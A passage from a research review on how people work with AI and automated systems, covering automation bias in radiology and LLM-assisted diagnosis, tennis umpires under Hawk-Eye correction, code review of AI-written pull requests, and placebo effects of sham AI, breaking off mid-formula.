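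Forty-two students looked for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group believed that a robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. In fact, Panda only moved a webcam over some boards, and the researchers had supplied the marks. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the computer could record how much of each board they uncovered and how long they searched.

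The robot's marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first three quarters of the session, but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter. Students who worked alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students who worked after the robot found 3.3.

Yet both groups uncovered about nine tenths of each board and sped up over the session, from about 19 seconds per image to about 11, with no significant difference between them in area or time. Both also said afterwards that they had put in a lot of effort. Cymek and colleagues think the robot group kept up the routine of moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. They point to an earlier experiment with an automated assistant, in which people opened the information that would have exposed an error, missed the error, and could not say afterwards what the information had been. If something similar happened here,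 a supervisor would not have detected it by monitoring search times.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin:

- The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07.
- The statistical comparisons of area and time leave out the last quarter, which is the only part where the robot missed anything. The averages for that quarter do look similar.
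- The researchers advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so different kinds of students may have signed up.
- Students who worked alone had spent three quarters of the session finding defects without help. The robot group had seen every defect marked, so they may have been less practised as well as less attentive.

The robot group was also far more careful than the simple model would predict. After 72 correct marks in a row, and with only course credit at stake, they had little reason to keep searching, but they still found two thirds of the unmarked defects. The instruction to look for what the robot had missed may have helped, or participants may have cared about doing the task properly. Onnasch and Panayotidis had found even less loafing in an earlier experiment where people filled gift bags with cotton balls. Working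 with a robot made no difference to how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made, though they tended to report trying less hard.

### When the machine can overrule the person

In tennis the roles are the other way round, because the machine checks the person. The simple model can be adapted to this. Suppose the machine corrects a share *c* of the person's errors, and being overruled costs her *S* in embarrassment or trouble. An error then costs her

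*(1 − c)L + cS*

instead of *L*. If being overruled is less unpleasant than letting an error stand, the machine works as a safety net and she will try less hard. If it is more unpleasant, she will try harder. And if some kinds of error are more unpleasant to have corrected than others, she may start to favour the less unpleasant kind.

In 2006, professional tennis began letting players challenge a limited number of the line umpires' decisions on whether a ball landed in or out. After a challenge, a big screen showed where the ball had landed according to Hawk-Eye, a camera system with a reported average error of 3.6 mm, and a wrong call was reversed in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared the umpires' initial calls in 109 men's matches without these challenges and 589 with them. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both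 sets of matches, so the researchers could judge all the calls by the same standard.

| Errors per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | No challenges | First calls, with challenges | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball was out, umpire called it in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Ball was in, umpire called it out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All errors | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

After adjustment for differences between the matches, the umpires' overall error rate on these balls fell by 1.1 percentage points. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the umpires became careless. The kind of error they made changed more clearly. For balls within 20 mm of the line, the share they called "in" rose from 43% to 49%. Their error rate on balls that landed just outside the line rose by 8.6 points from about 25%, and they made fewer errors on balls just inside.

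The rules give umpires who want to avoid trouble a reason to call doubtful balls in. When a review reverses a wrong "in" call, the challenger usually gets the point. But a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or have the players replay it, and players may dispute that decision.

After a review reversed one of their calls during a match, umpires also made that type of call less often on close balls. In the main comparison, they reacted more strongly to a reversed "out" call than to a reversed "in" call. They also reacted more strongly to a reversed "out" call than to a challenge that left an "out" call standing, which suggests that they responded to being wrong in public and not just to being challenged.

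An earlier version of the paper, titled *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, attributed the shift to the psychological discomfort of being overruled. In the current version, Almog and colleagues treat shame as one of several possible explanations, along with concern for reputation, learning from the corrections, and a wish to avoid disputes over the point. Their data can't separate these explanations.

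The data also don't measure how hard the umpires tried. Errors fell by 2.3 points on balls hit during rallies but not on serves, which are much faster. Extra attention may help more on slower balls, though the difference between rally shots and serves could be due to chance. On serves within 20 mm of the line, errors rose by 7.3 points.

The comparison is also weakened by timing, which no adjustment can fix. Nearly all the matches without challenges came earlier, so something else might have changed in the meantime. An official who had helped introduce Hawk-Eye told the researchers that umpires had not been instructed to call more balls in. But when the researchers used only tournaments they had observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Almog and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of baseball, which report that umpires also adjusted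 their close calls after the major league introduced a similar challenge system.

Umpires' errors before such a system is introduced are a poor guide to its value. Applying the same correction rates to their earlier errors predicts 10.2 remaining errors per 100 close balls, but only 9.0 remained. The umpires' response made the total lower than predicted but left more wrong "in" calls, 4.1 instead of 3.7. In a setting where that kind of error did more than about four times as much harm as the other kind, the same response would make the system less valuable than predicted. People may respond differently again when an AI assesses them without being able to reverse their decisions.

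### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Like the recruiters, software developers who review AI-written code are checking a machine's work, but they also have to cope with how much it produces. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues usually review before accepting. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

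The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
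| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while her approvals without comments roughly doubled. This looks more like a shortage of time than an increase in trust. In the simple model, a heavier workload raises *k*, because time spent on one pull request leaves less for the others. Effort per case then falls even if the reviewer thinks the AI is no more reliable than before.

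He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance. So developers do not seem to have singled out AI-written code for lighter checking. They may have checked code less carefully because an automated reviewer had already looked at it, but automated review and workload grew together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

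The study measures throughput and the traces that reviewers leave, not their effort. An approval without comment can come from a developer who read every line and found nothing wrong, or from one who didn't read the code at all. A long wait before acceptance may mean that the reviewer was thinking carefully or was busy with other work. To measure effort, researchers would need to know what reviewers opened and how long they spent reading it, and the robot experiment suggests that even this might not be enough.

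The available signs of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same part of the company's code. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. These measures are less able to detect slower damage, because developers undo a change or fix a defect only after somebody notices a problem.

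## How an AI's answer shifts human judgement

People who work hard on a case can still decide it differently because they have seen an AI's answer. An answer such as "cancer" or "pneumonia" is a conclusion they have to weigh against their own, whereas a mark on an image directs their attention to a place.

A doctor who sees an AI's diagnosis may use it as evidence. If the AI is usually right, its answer makes that diagnosis more probable, much as a blood test would, and she combines it with what she can see for herself. The answer may also act as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. If she reads "pneumonia" before she looks at an X-ray, she may search for signs of pneumonia and count ambiguous shadows as evidence of it. She then believes she has confirmed the answer independently, although it influenced what she saw. Or she may accept the answer without forming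 a view of her own.

People can respond to an AI's answer in different ways and still reach the same decision. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong answer may have weighed it sensibly and been unlucky, or she may not have thought about the case at all. We can't tell which from one case, but we sometimes can from a pattern over many cases.

### A changed threshold or a lost ability

Signal detection theory is a standard model of decisions like these. It assumes that every case gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Diseased cases usually give more than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap, so she needs a threshold above which she will recall a patient. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the usual formulas:

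*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

*c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]*

The hit rate is sensitivity under another name, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(20%) is −0.84. The first quantity, *d′*, measures how well she tells diseased cases from healthy ones. The second, *c*, measures her threshold, and a positive value means that she is reluctant to recall. (Researchers often call *d′* "sensitivity", which is confusing, because it is not the share of cancers found.)

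A hypothetical reader recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases when she works alone. Her *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7, and her *c* is 0. The other rows show two ways she might respond when the AI's answer is "normal".

| | Cancers recalled | Healthy cases recalled | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |
| After "normal", with a higher threshold | 51% | 5% | 1.7 | 0.8 |
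| After "normal", with a higher threshold and a less careful look | 34% | 11% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If she only raises her threshold, she misses many more cancers but also clears more healthy women, and she separates the two groups as well as before. If she also looks less carefully, her *d′* falls by half. Using the AI's answer as evidence should change only *c*, while ceasing to think lowers *d′*. Anchoring is harder to identify because, if it adds the same bias to every case, it looks exactly like a change of threshold, though a larger one than the AI's accuracy justifies.

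The figures from Alberdi and colleagues' mammography experiment suggest mostly a change of threshold. On images without marks, *c* was about 1.2 for readers with the program and 0.6 for readers without it. *d′* was also lower for readers with the program, at 0.75 against 1.07, but the two groups were different people judging a small set of images, so the difference in *d′* is much less certain.

### Wrong ratings beside mammograms

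An explicit wrong answer can mislead a reader more than a missing mark, because it gives them a particular mistake to copy. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a sham AI that gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. The suggestions were categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale radiologists use to rate how suspicious a breast image is.

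| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A typical inexperienced radiologist therefore rated two or three of the 12 correctly, while a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggested category that was too high.

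But this compares ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, not with and without an AI. The gap of 60 percentage points for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 50% correctly by themselves, for example, each would account for about half. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that an AI in clinical use would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how often they do.

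The same difficulty affects any study that equates agreement with influence. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, but some residents would probably have made the same mistake without the suggestion.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. Some marks were on harmless variants, such as the funnel-shaped start of a small branch. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The figures were 18 and 14 for moderately experienced readers, and 19 and 19 for very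 experienced readers. Experience reduced the effect in the mammography experiment and seems to have removed it here. However, the nine readers were split into three groups, so one unusual person could change the result.

### An answer that stays on the record

A doctor may also follow an AI because disagreeing with it could get her into trouble. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this by changing what radiologists believed would happen to the AI's result afterwards.

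Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, a sham AI labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal". It made the same 12 errors every time, labelling four patients with cancer as normal and eight without cancer as abnormal. Before one of the two middle sessions, the experimenter told the radiologists that the AI's results would be saved, and before the other that they would not. Of the five radiologists in the final analysis, three had the "saved" session first. In the last session, the radiologists again believed that the results would be saved, and a box also marked the suspicious area on every X-ray labelled abnormal.

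| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, where the AI's answer was wrongly "Normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded follow-up scans, where the AI's answer was wrongly "Abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong answers had the largest effect. Without AI, the radiologists hardly ever missed these four cancers, so the cases weren't hard. When the AI wrongly labelled them "Normal", the radiologists missed between a fifth and a third of them. The unaided session always came first, but a general decline over the sessions doesn't explain the extra misses, because the same radiologists did better with the AI than without it when its answers were right.

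Knowing that the AI's result would be kept on file had a much smaller effect. When radiologists knew this, unneeded scans rose by 5.5 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.03), and missed cancers rose by 6.3 points, which was not (p = 0.13). A general change in willingness to order scans would have moved these two errors in opposite directions. An increase in both is what one would expect if the radiologists were more inclined to agree with the AI whatever its answer was. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with an AI seems legally safer when its answer is on file.

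The result is interesting, but the evidence is very thin. The researchers excluded one radiologist, who suspected that the study was about his or her own behaviour and had not noticed the difference between keeping and deleting. Five radiologists and eight wrongly labelled healthy patients make 40 readings per session, and 5.5% of 40 is about two readings, though the percentages come from a statistical model and don't convert exactly. However, nobody in the experiment faced a real lawsuit, and a real record might influence doctors more than a pretended one.

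Missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% in the session with boxes, even though those four X-rays had no box because the AI's answer for them was "Normal". Bernstein and colleagues think the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving more for these X-rays. But the session with boxes was always the last of the four sessions, so practice with the images might also explain the drop.

### The same advice from a colleague

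Doctors sometimes follow bad advice from each other, so *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they find advice more persuasive when they believe it comes from an AI. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in them. Each diagnosed eight cases with the help of written advice, which was accurate in six and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

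Labelling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses, but the quality of the advice made a difference of about 40% for radiologists and 38% for the other doctors. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it about as much. Asking doctors how much they trust an AI is therefore a poor way to measure how much they rely on it.

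Of the two groups of physicians, radiologists in particular rated the inaccurate advice as lower in quality, and both groups were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Many of the physicians had some doubt but did not act on it. Wrong advice did the most damage in two cases where the abnormality was in a part of the X-ray that doctors often neglect, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A doctor has little reason to look there if the advice already accounts for the patient's symptoms.

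Gaube and colleagues also report that, of the two cases with inaccurate advice, 28% of radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. They call the first group susceptible and the second critical. Two cases per person are weak evidence for this distinction, since tossing a coin for each case would put 25% in each group. The other physicians did worse, with 42% getting both wrong and 17% getting both right.

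The source of an opinion may still matter. In the double-reading experiment with four radiologists, second readers overturned wrong first opinions more readily when an AI had given them. They may have been more suspicious of a machine because their only task was to review an opinion, whereas Gaube's physicians had to make a diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues also note that doctors in ordinary practice usually look at a case before they ask a colleague about it, but an AI's answer may be there from the start, when it can most easily anchor their judgement.

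### Advice from a language model

Language models give fluent reasons for their answers. Checking those reasons can take a doctor nearly as much thought as working out the diagnosis, so one hope is that training doctors in the models' weaknesses will keep them from being misled.

Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who had received such training in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, included 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with errors deliberately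 inserted in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given a set in which half the recommendations contained errors averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with error-free recommendations, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the others.

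So the course did not fully protect these doctors from the AI's errors. As *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. There was also no group working without a language model, so the trial shows that doctors do worse with an AI that is sometimes wrong than with one that is right, but not that they do worse than with no AI.

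A follow-up trial tested a way to help doctors identify the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation's accuracy, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

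The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only make doctors more or less trusting in general. The traffic light differs from case to case and can show them which recommendations to doubt. It is probably the part that mattered, but the trial can't confirm this because the doctors got both together. The traffic light also gives doctors a second opinion from other AI systems, which makes it more than a nudge. Those systems may easily detect an error that a researcher has inserted into an otherwise sound recommendation. They might be worse at detecting a language model's own errors, because other models may make the same ones.

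Both trials used written cases that already contained all the information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language-model advice comes from static tasks like these. In its own simulation, suggestions appeared while the physician was still talking to the patient. A wrong suggestion at that stage could affect which questions the physician asks, and therefore what evidence is available later to correct the mistake.

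### When following the AI is reasonable

An adviser who is usually right should change your mind, and sometimes this will make you wrong. Consider again the invented reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases alone. Suppose that half of the cases are cancers, that misses and false alarms are equally bad, and that the AI has the same error rates as she does but makes its errors independently of hers. The AI's answer is "normal" for 20% of cancers and 80% of healthy cases, so that answer divides the odds of cancer by four. Her best response is to raise her threshold by

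*ln(4)/d′ = 1.39/1.68 = 0.82*

and to lower it by the same amount when the answer is "cancer". This gives the following results:

| | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled, where the AI is right | 80% | 95% |
| Cancers recalled, where the AI is wrong | 80% | 51% |
| All decisions correct | 80% | 86% |

She does much worse on the cancers the AI misses, even though she is making the best possible use of its answers. A fall in accuracy on an AI's errors therefore shows that someone relied on it too much only if the fall is larger than the AI's accuracy justifies, or if the person's *d′* drops.

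The formula also implies that a better reader should move less. With a *d′* of 3, the right change is 0.46. The experienced radiologists who resisted wrong answers may have done so because they had better evidence of their own, not because they were more sceptical of AI. If the AI tends to fail on the same cases as the reader, its answer adds less to what she already knows, so she should move less than the formula suggests.

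In this example, the reader's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones is the same as her ability to read the image. When the AI's answer is "normal", she accepts 95% of the correct answers and 49% of the wrong ones, which again gives a *d′* of 1.7. If she stops examining the image carefully, she loses her only way to catch the AI's errors.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance by counting the acceptance of correct advice as a hit and the acceptance of wrong advice as a false alarm. Where the data include people's first judgements, it uses only the cases in which these differed from the AI's, because someone who already agreed with the AI can't be said to have accepted its advice.

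People can be very poor at telling an AI's correct advice from its wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, and different groups saw it in more or less detail. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. In another, they followed 77.4% and 64.6%. Treating these shares as hits and false alarms gives a *d′* of about 0.3 in the first condition and 0.4 in the second. The presentation changed how readily people followed the advice but hardly changed how well they chose which advice to follow.

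Participants in that experiment rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they rejected was correct. If they had followed all of the advice, they would have been right in 75% of trials, but they were right in at most 64%. Telling such people to be more sceptical would cause more errors than it prevented.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment also ignored good advice. When the suggested category was correct, every group still chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Someone who copied all of the last 40 suggestions would have rated 28 mammograms correctly. At the rates Dratsch and colleagues report, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 25 of the 40 correctly, and a very experienced one between 28 and 29.

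Doctors may lose even more by ignoring a language model that diagnoses better than they do. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4, a model now long superseded, with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 50 physicians' median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have prompted the model badly and never received them, but the trial did not measure which.

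An AI can help people decide when to follow it by indicating when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people may do better with a less accurate AI if its confidence better predicts its errors. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. If an AI is right 85% of the time but equally confident about everything, her best option is to always follow it. Another AI is right only 80% of the time, but it is highly confident in 60% of cases and right in 98% of those. If she follows it in those cases and relies on her own judgement in the rest, she will be right about 87% of the time.

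## What changes when people believe an AI is present, judging them or learning from them

Most experiments on AI advice mix the effect of the advice with the effect of knowing that an AI gave it. Researchers can separate the two effects by telling people that an AI is helping when none is, or by keeping the AI's output the same and changing what people believe about it or about who is watching.

The idea of a helper that does nothing comes from medicine, where patients often feel better after taking a sugar pill they believe is a drug. A similar placebo effect could inflate the results of AI trials, because people usually know when they are working with an AI. If that knowledge alone improved their work, researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the AI's help.

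### Help from an AI that did not exist

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble letters to form words. They told participants that an AI would read their heart rate and facial expression through the webcam and choose puzzles to suit them. But nothing analysed the video, and the puzzles did not adapt. In the second of two online experiments, 75 people did 40 puzzles with the supposed AI and 40 without it.

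Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, gave 64 people in a laboratory a faster task. A letter flashed up for a twentieth of a second, and they pressed a key to show which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. Electrodes on their fingers supposedly let an AI adjust the pace to their stress. Each person did 200 trials with the AI "active" and 200 with it "inactive", but the pace was random in both.

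In the most recent of these experiments, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (Von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The researchers told them in one condition that machine learning would correct and speed up the cursor, and in another that a sensor under the left hand would let an AI adapt the mouse to their body. The researchers also staged a small set-up error to make the connection look real. None of the students suspected the deception, even when asked about it directly.

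| | What people thought they would score, with / without the sham AI | What they scored, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues | 24.4 / 21.1 of 40 puzzles | 24.5 / 24.3 |
| Kloft and colleagues | 142 / 130 of 200 letters (average of estimates before and after) | 180 / 179 |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 5.6 / 3.6 on a seven-point scale | 5.6 / 5.5 bits per second, a joint measure of speed and accuracy |

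Expectations rose in all three experiments and performance hardly moved. The puzzle solvers' forecast with the AI was actually about right. They had underestimated themselves without it, so the belief corrected their modesty and did nothing for their puzzles. They also rated their performance higher with the AI afterwards, when they had seen both conditions. The students with the mouse gave no clearly better ratings on standard questionnaires about workload and usability, but many described the supposedly AI-assisted mouse as smoother or faster when interviewed. (Experienced programmers have made a similar mistake about their own speed with AI tools.)

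Kosch and colleagues found that people who expected more from the AI did better with it, relative to their performance without it. They treat this as partial support for an effect on performance. But average performance did not change, so if high expectations helped some people, low expectations must have hurt others by about as much. A more mundane explanation is that people forecast their scores before each set of puzzles, and by the second set they had some idea how they were doing, so their forecasts may have reflected their performance rather than affected it.

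Only Kloft and colleagues report an improvement in performance, and it was tiny. When people thought the AI was active, they answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%. Using a standard model of quick decisions, in which people collect evidence until they have enough to respond, the researchers conclude that participants collected evidence slightly faster in that condition. Practice had about three times as large an effect on speed, making responses 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

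I would not put much weight on the 7 milliseconds.

The analysis allowed people to differ in their overall speed but apparently not in how they responded to the sham AI, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Kloft and colleagues give a standardised difference of 0.12. For the 58 people in this analysis, that is a *t* of about 0.9, which could easily arise by chance. The difference also did not depend on whether people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI, which is odd if belief caused it. The mouse experiment can't resolve this, because 28 students are too few to detect a change of about 1%.

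Kloft and colleagues also told half of their participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse. These people still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the unfavourable description. Those who didn't have to pass a comprehension check expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI, while those who did expected about three more. Some of the optimism therefore came from people who hadn't taken in the warning, though even those who passed the check expected to be faster with the AI.

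Belief might change what people attempt even if it doesn't change how well they do. In *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) fitted people with a cap that records brain activity and told them that an AI would use the readings to play inaudible sounds that sharpen the mind. In fact, the cap played no sounds. Participants then turned over cards one at a time, collecting points until they stopped or hit a card that deducted far more. They saw the cards face up for a second before the computer shuffled them too fast to follow, and the sounds were supposed to help them keep track. The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the sounds and 347 without.

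Participants did not clearly take more risks with the AI. They turned over an estimated 0.8 or so more cards per round, with a 95% interval from 0.4 fewer to 2 more. For comparison, people turned over about eight more cards when the deck held one losing card instead of three. Villa and colleagues found that people who expected a larger gain from the AI took more risks with it. But the claim in their subtitle, that anticipating augmentation increases risk-taking, is stronger than the evidence, because they did not assign expectations at random, and adding expectations to their statistical model did not improve its predictions.

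Participants in all of these experiments were told that the sham AI would sharpen their abilities or adjust the task. None were told that it would do part of their work. The evidence that belief makes people relax comes from tasks where they could leave some of the work to the AI. In Du-Crow's eye-movement work, people looked at less of a mammogram when they knew that software would mark it afterwards. A placebo experiment that finds no boost therefore doesn't show that people who expect such help will search as hard as people who don't.

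### A teammate called Alice

*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025) reports that teams flew worse with a teammate they believed to be an AI. Each team of three steered one spacecraft through a series of rings in virtual reality, with one member controlling left and right, one up and down, and one the speed. Ten teams were made up entirely of participants. In another twelve, two participants flew with "Alice", an experimenter using a voice changer whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice always controlled the speed.

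The teams with Alice got through fewer rings, and the overall difference was statistically significant. The people on those teams also pressed their controls more often, talked less, and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. Qin and colleagues attribute the poorer performance to the presence of an AI teammate.

But the researchers did not hold the teammate's behaviour constant when they changed the label. Alice was an expert who flew from an ordinary monitor and had trained to act consistently. In the human teams, the person controlling the speed was a beginner in a headset who learned alongside the others. The researchers ran the two kinds of team in separate phases and did not assign people to them at random. They also excluded 13 of the 23 human teams, because of technical faults or because somebody could not finish all three sessions, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Alice pressed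 her controls about as often as the human speed pilots did, but that does not show when she pressed them or how fast the team was going.

The timing is also hard to explain as an effect of the label. Participants rated Alice as less helpful than human speed pilots after the first session, but the ratings were similar by the third, and trust in her rose throughout. If distrust of an AI had caused the poor flying, the performance gap should have been widest in the first session. It was not statistically significant then, but it was clear in the second and third. Three beginners learning together might well come to outperform two beginners whose partner always flies the same way.

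Testing the effect of the label would require the same expert to fly with every team, with half of the teams believing she was human. Gaube and colleagues ran an equivalent test with written advice on chest X-rays, and the AI label made no significant difference to physicians' accuracy. Von Felten and colleagues cite a similar result from Leffrang and Mueller, who found that calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not whether they took its advice.

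### Under assessment, and as a teacher

People have more reason to change their behaviour when an AI will judge it or learn from it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) compared people who expected an AI to assess them, as in a job application, with people who expected a human to do so. Across twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and played down their intuition and emotions. The researchers attribute this to a common belief that AI systems give the most weight to analytical qualities.

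Both groups expected to be assessed, so nervousness about being judged can't explain the difference. People chose to show a different side of themselves, which isn't a change in ability but could still affect who gets the job. An employer who replaces human interviewers with an AI will be comparing answers that applicants have tailored to the AI. Tennis umpires also changed their behaviour once a machine could overrule them, and the change was clearer in the kind of calls they made than in their overall accuracy.

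*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) studied people who believed that an AI would learn from their choices in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so rejecting an unfair offer costs that player money. Across five experiments, people who were told that their responses would train an AI were more likely to reject unfair offers than people who were not, even when they would not benefit from the AI they were training.

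This change persisted in a later session, where participants who had trained the AI kept playing in much the same way even after learning that their choices would no longer train one. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a new habit, though participants may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. Either would be a problem for an experiment in which the same people work first with an AI and then without one. A washout period, which gives people time to forget particular cases, may do little to change a general approach they have adopted.

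Neither line of research used a task with right and wrong answers, so neither can show whether people perform better or worse when they expect an AI to judge them or learn from them.

### When an evaluator can see who used the AI

Freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, made more mistakes when a person could see how much they relied on an AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), Almog, who is also the first author of the tennis study, hired 450 of them in the United States to identify what was in 50 blurred images. For each image, they chose one of 16 categories, saw an AI's answer, and could switch to it if it differed from their own. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

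An HR specialist would then score the workers, and a better score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. For one group, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. For the other two, the specialist would also see how often each worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same kind of help.

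When only their accuracy was visible, workers switched answers on 30.5% of images. When their switching was visible too, they switched on 26.2%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. In a job of 50 images, that means about two fewer switches and one or two more mistakes, so most of the switches they didn't make would have corrected an error. Workers whose switching was visible also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate.

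Almog describes the choice with a simple rule. A worker who disagrees with the AI switches if

*p < κ − λ*

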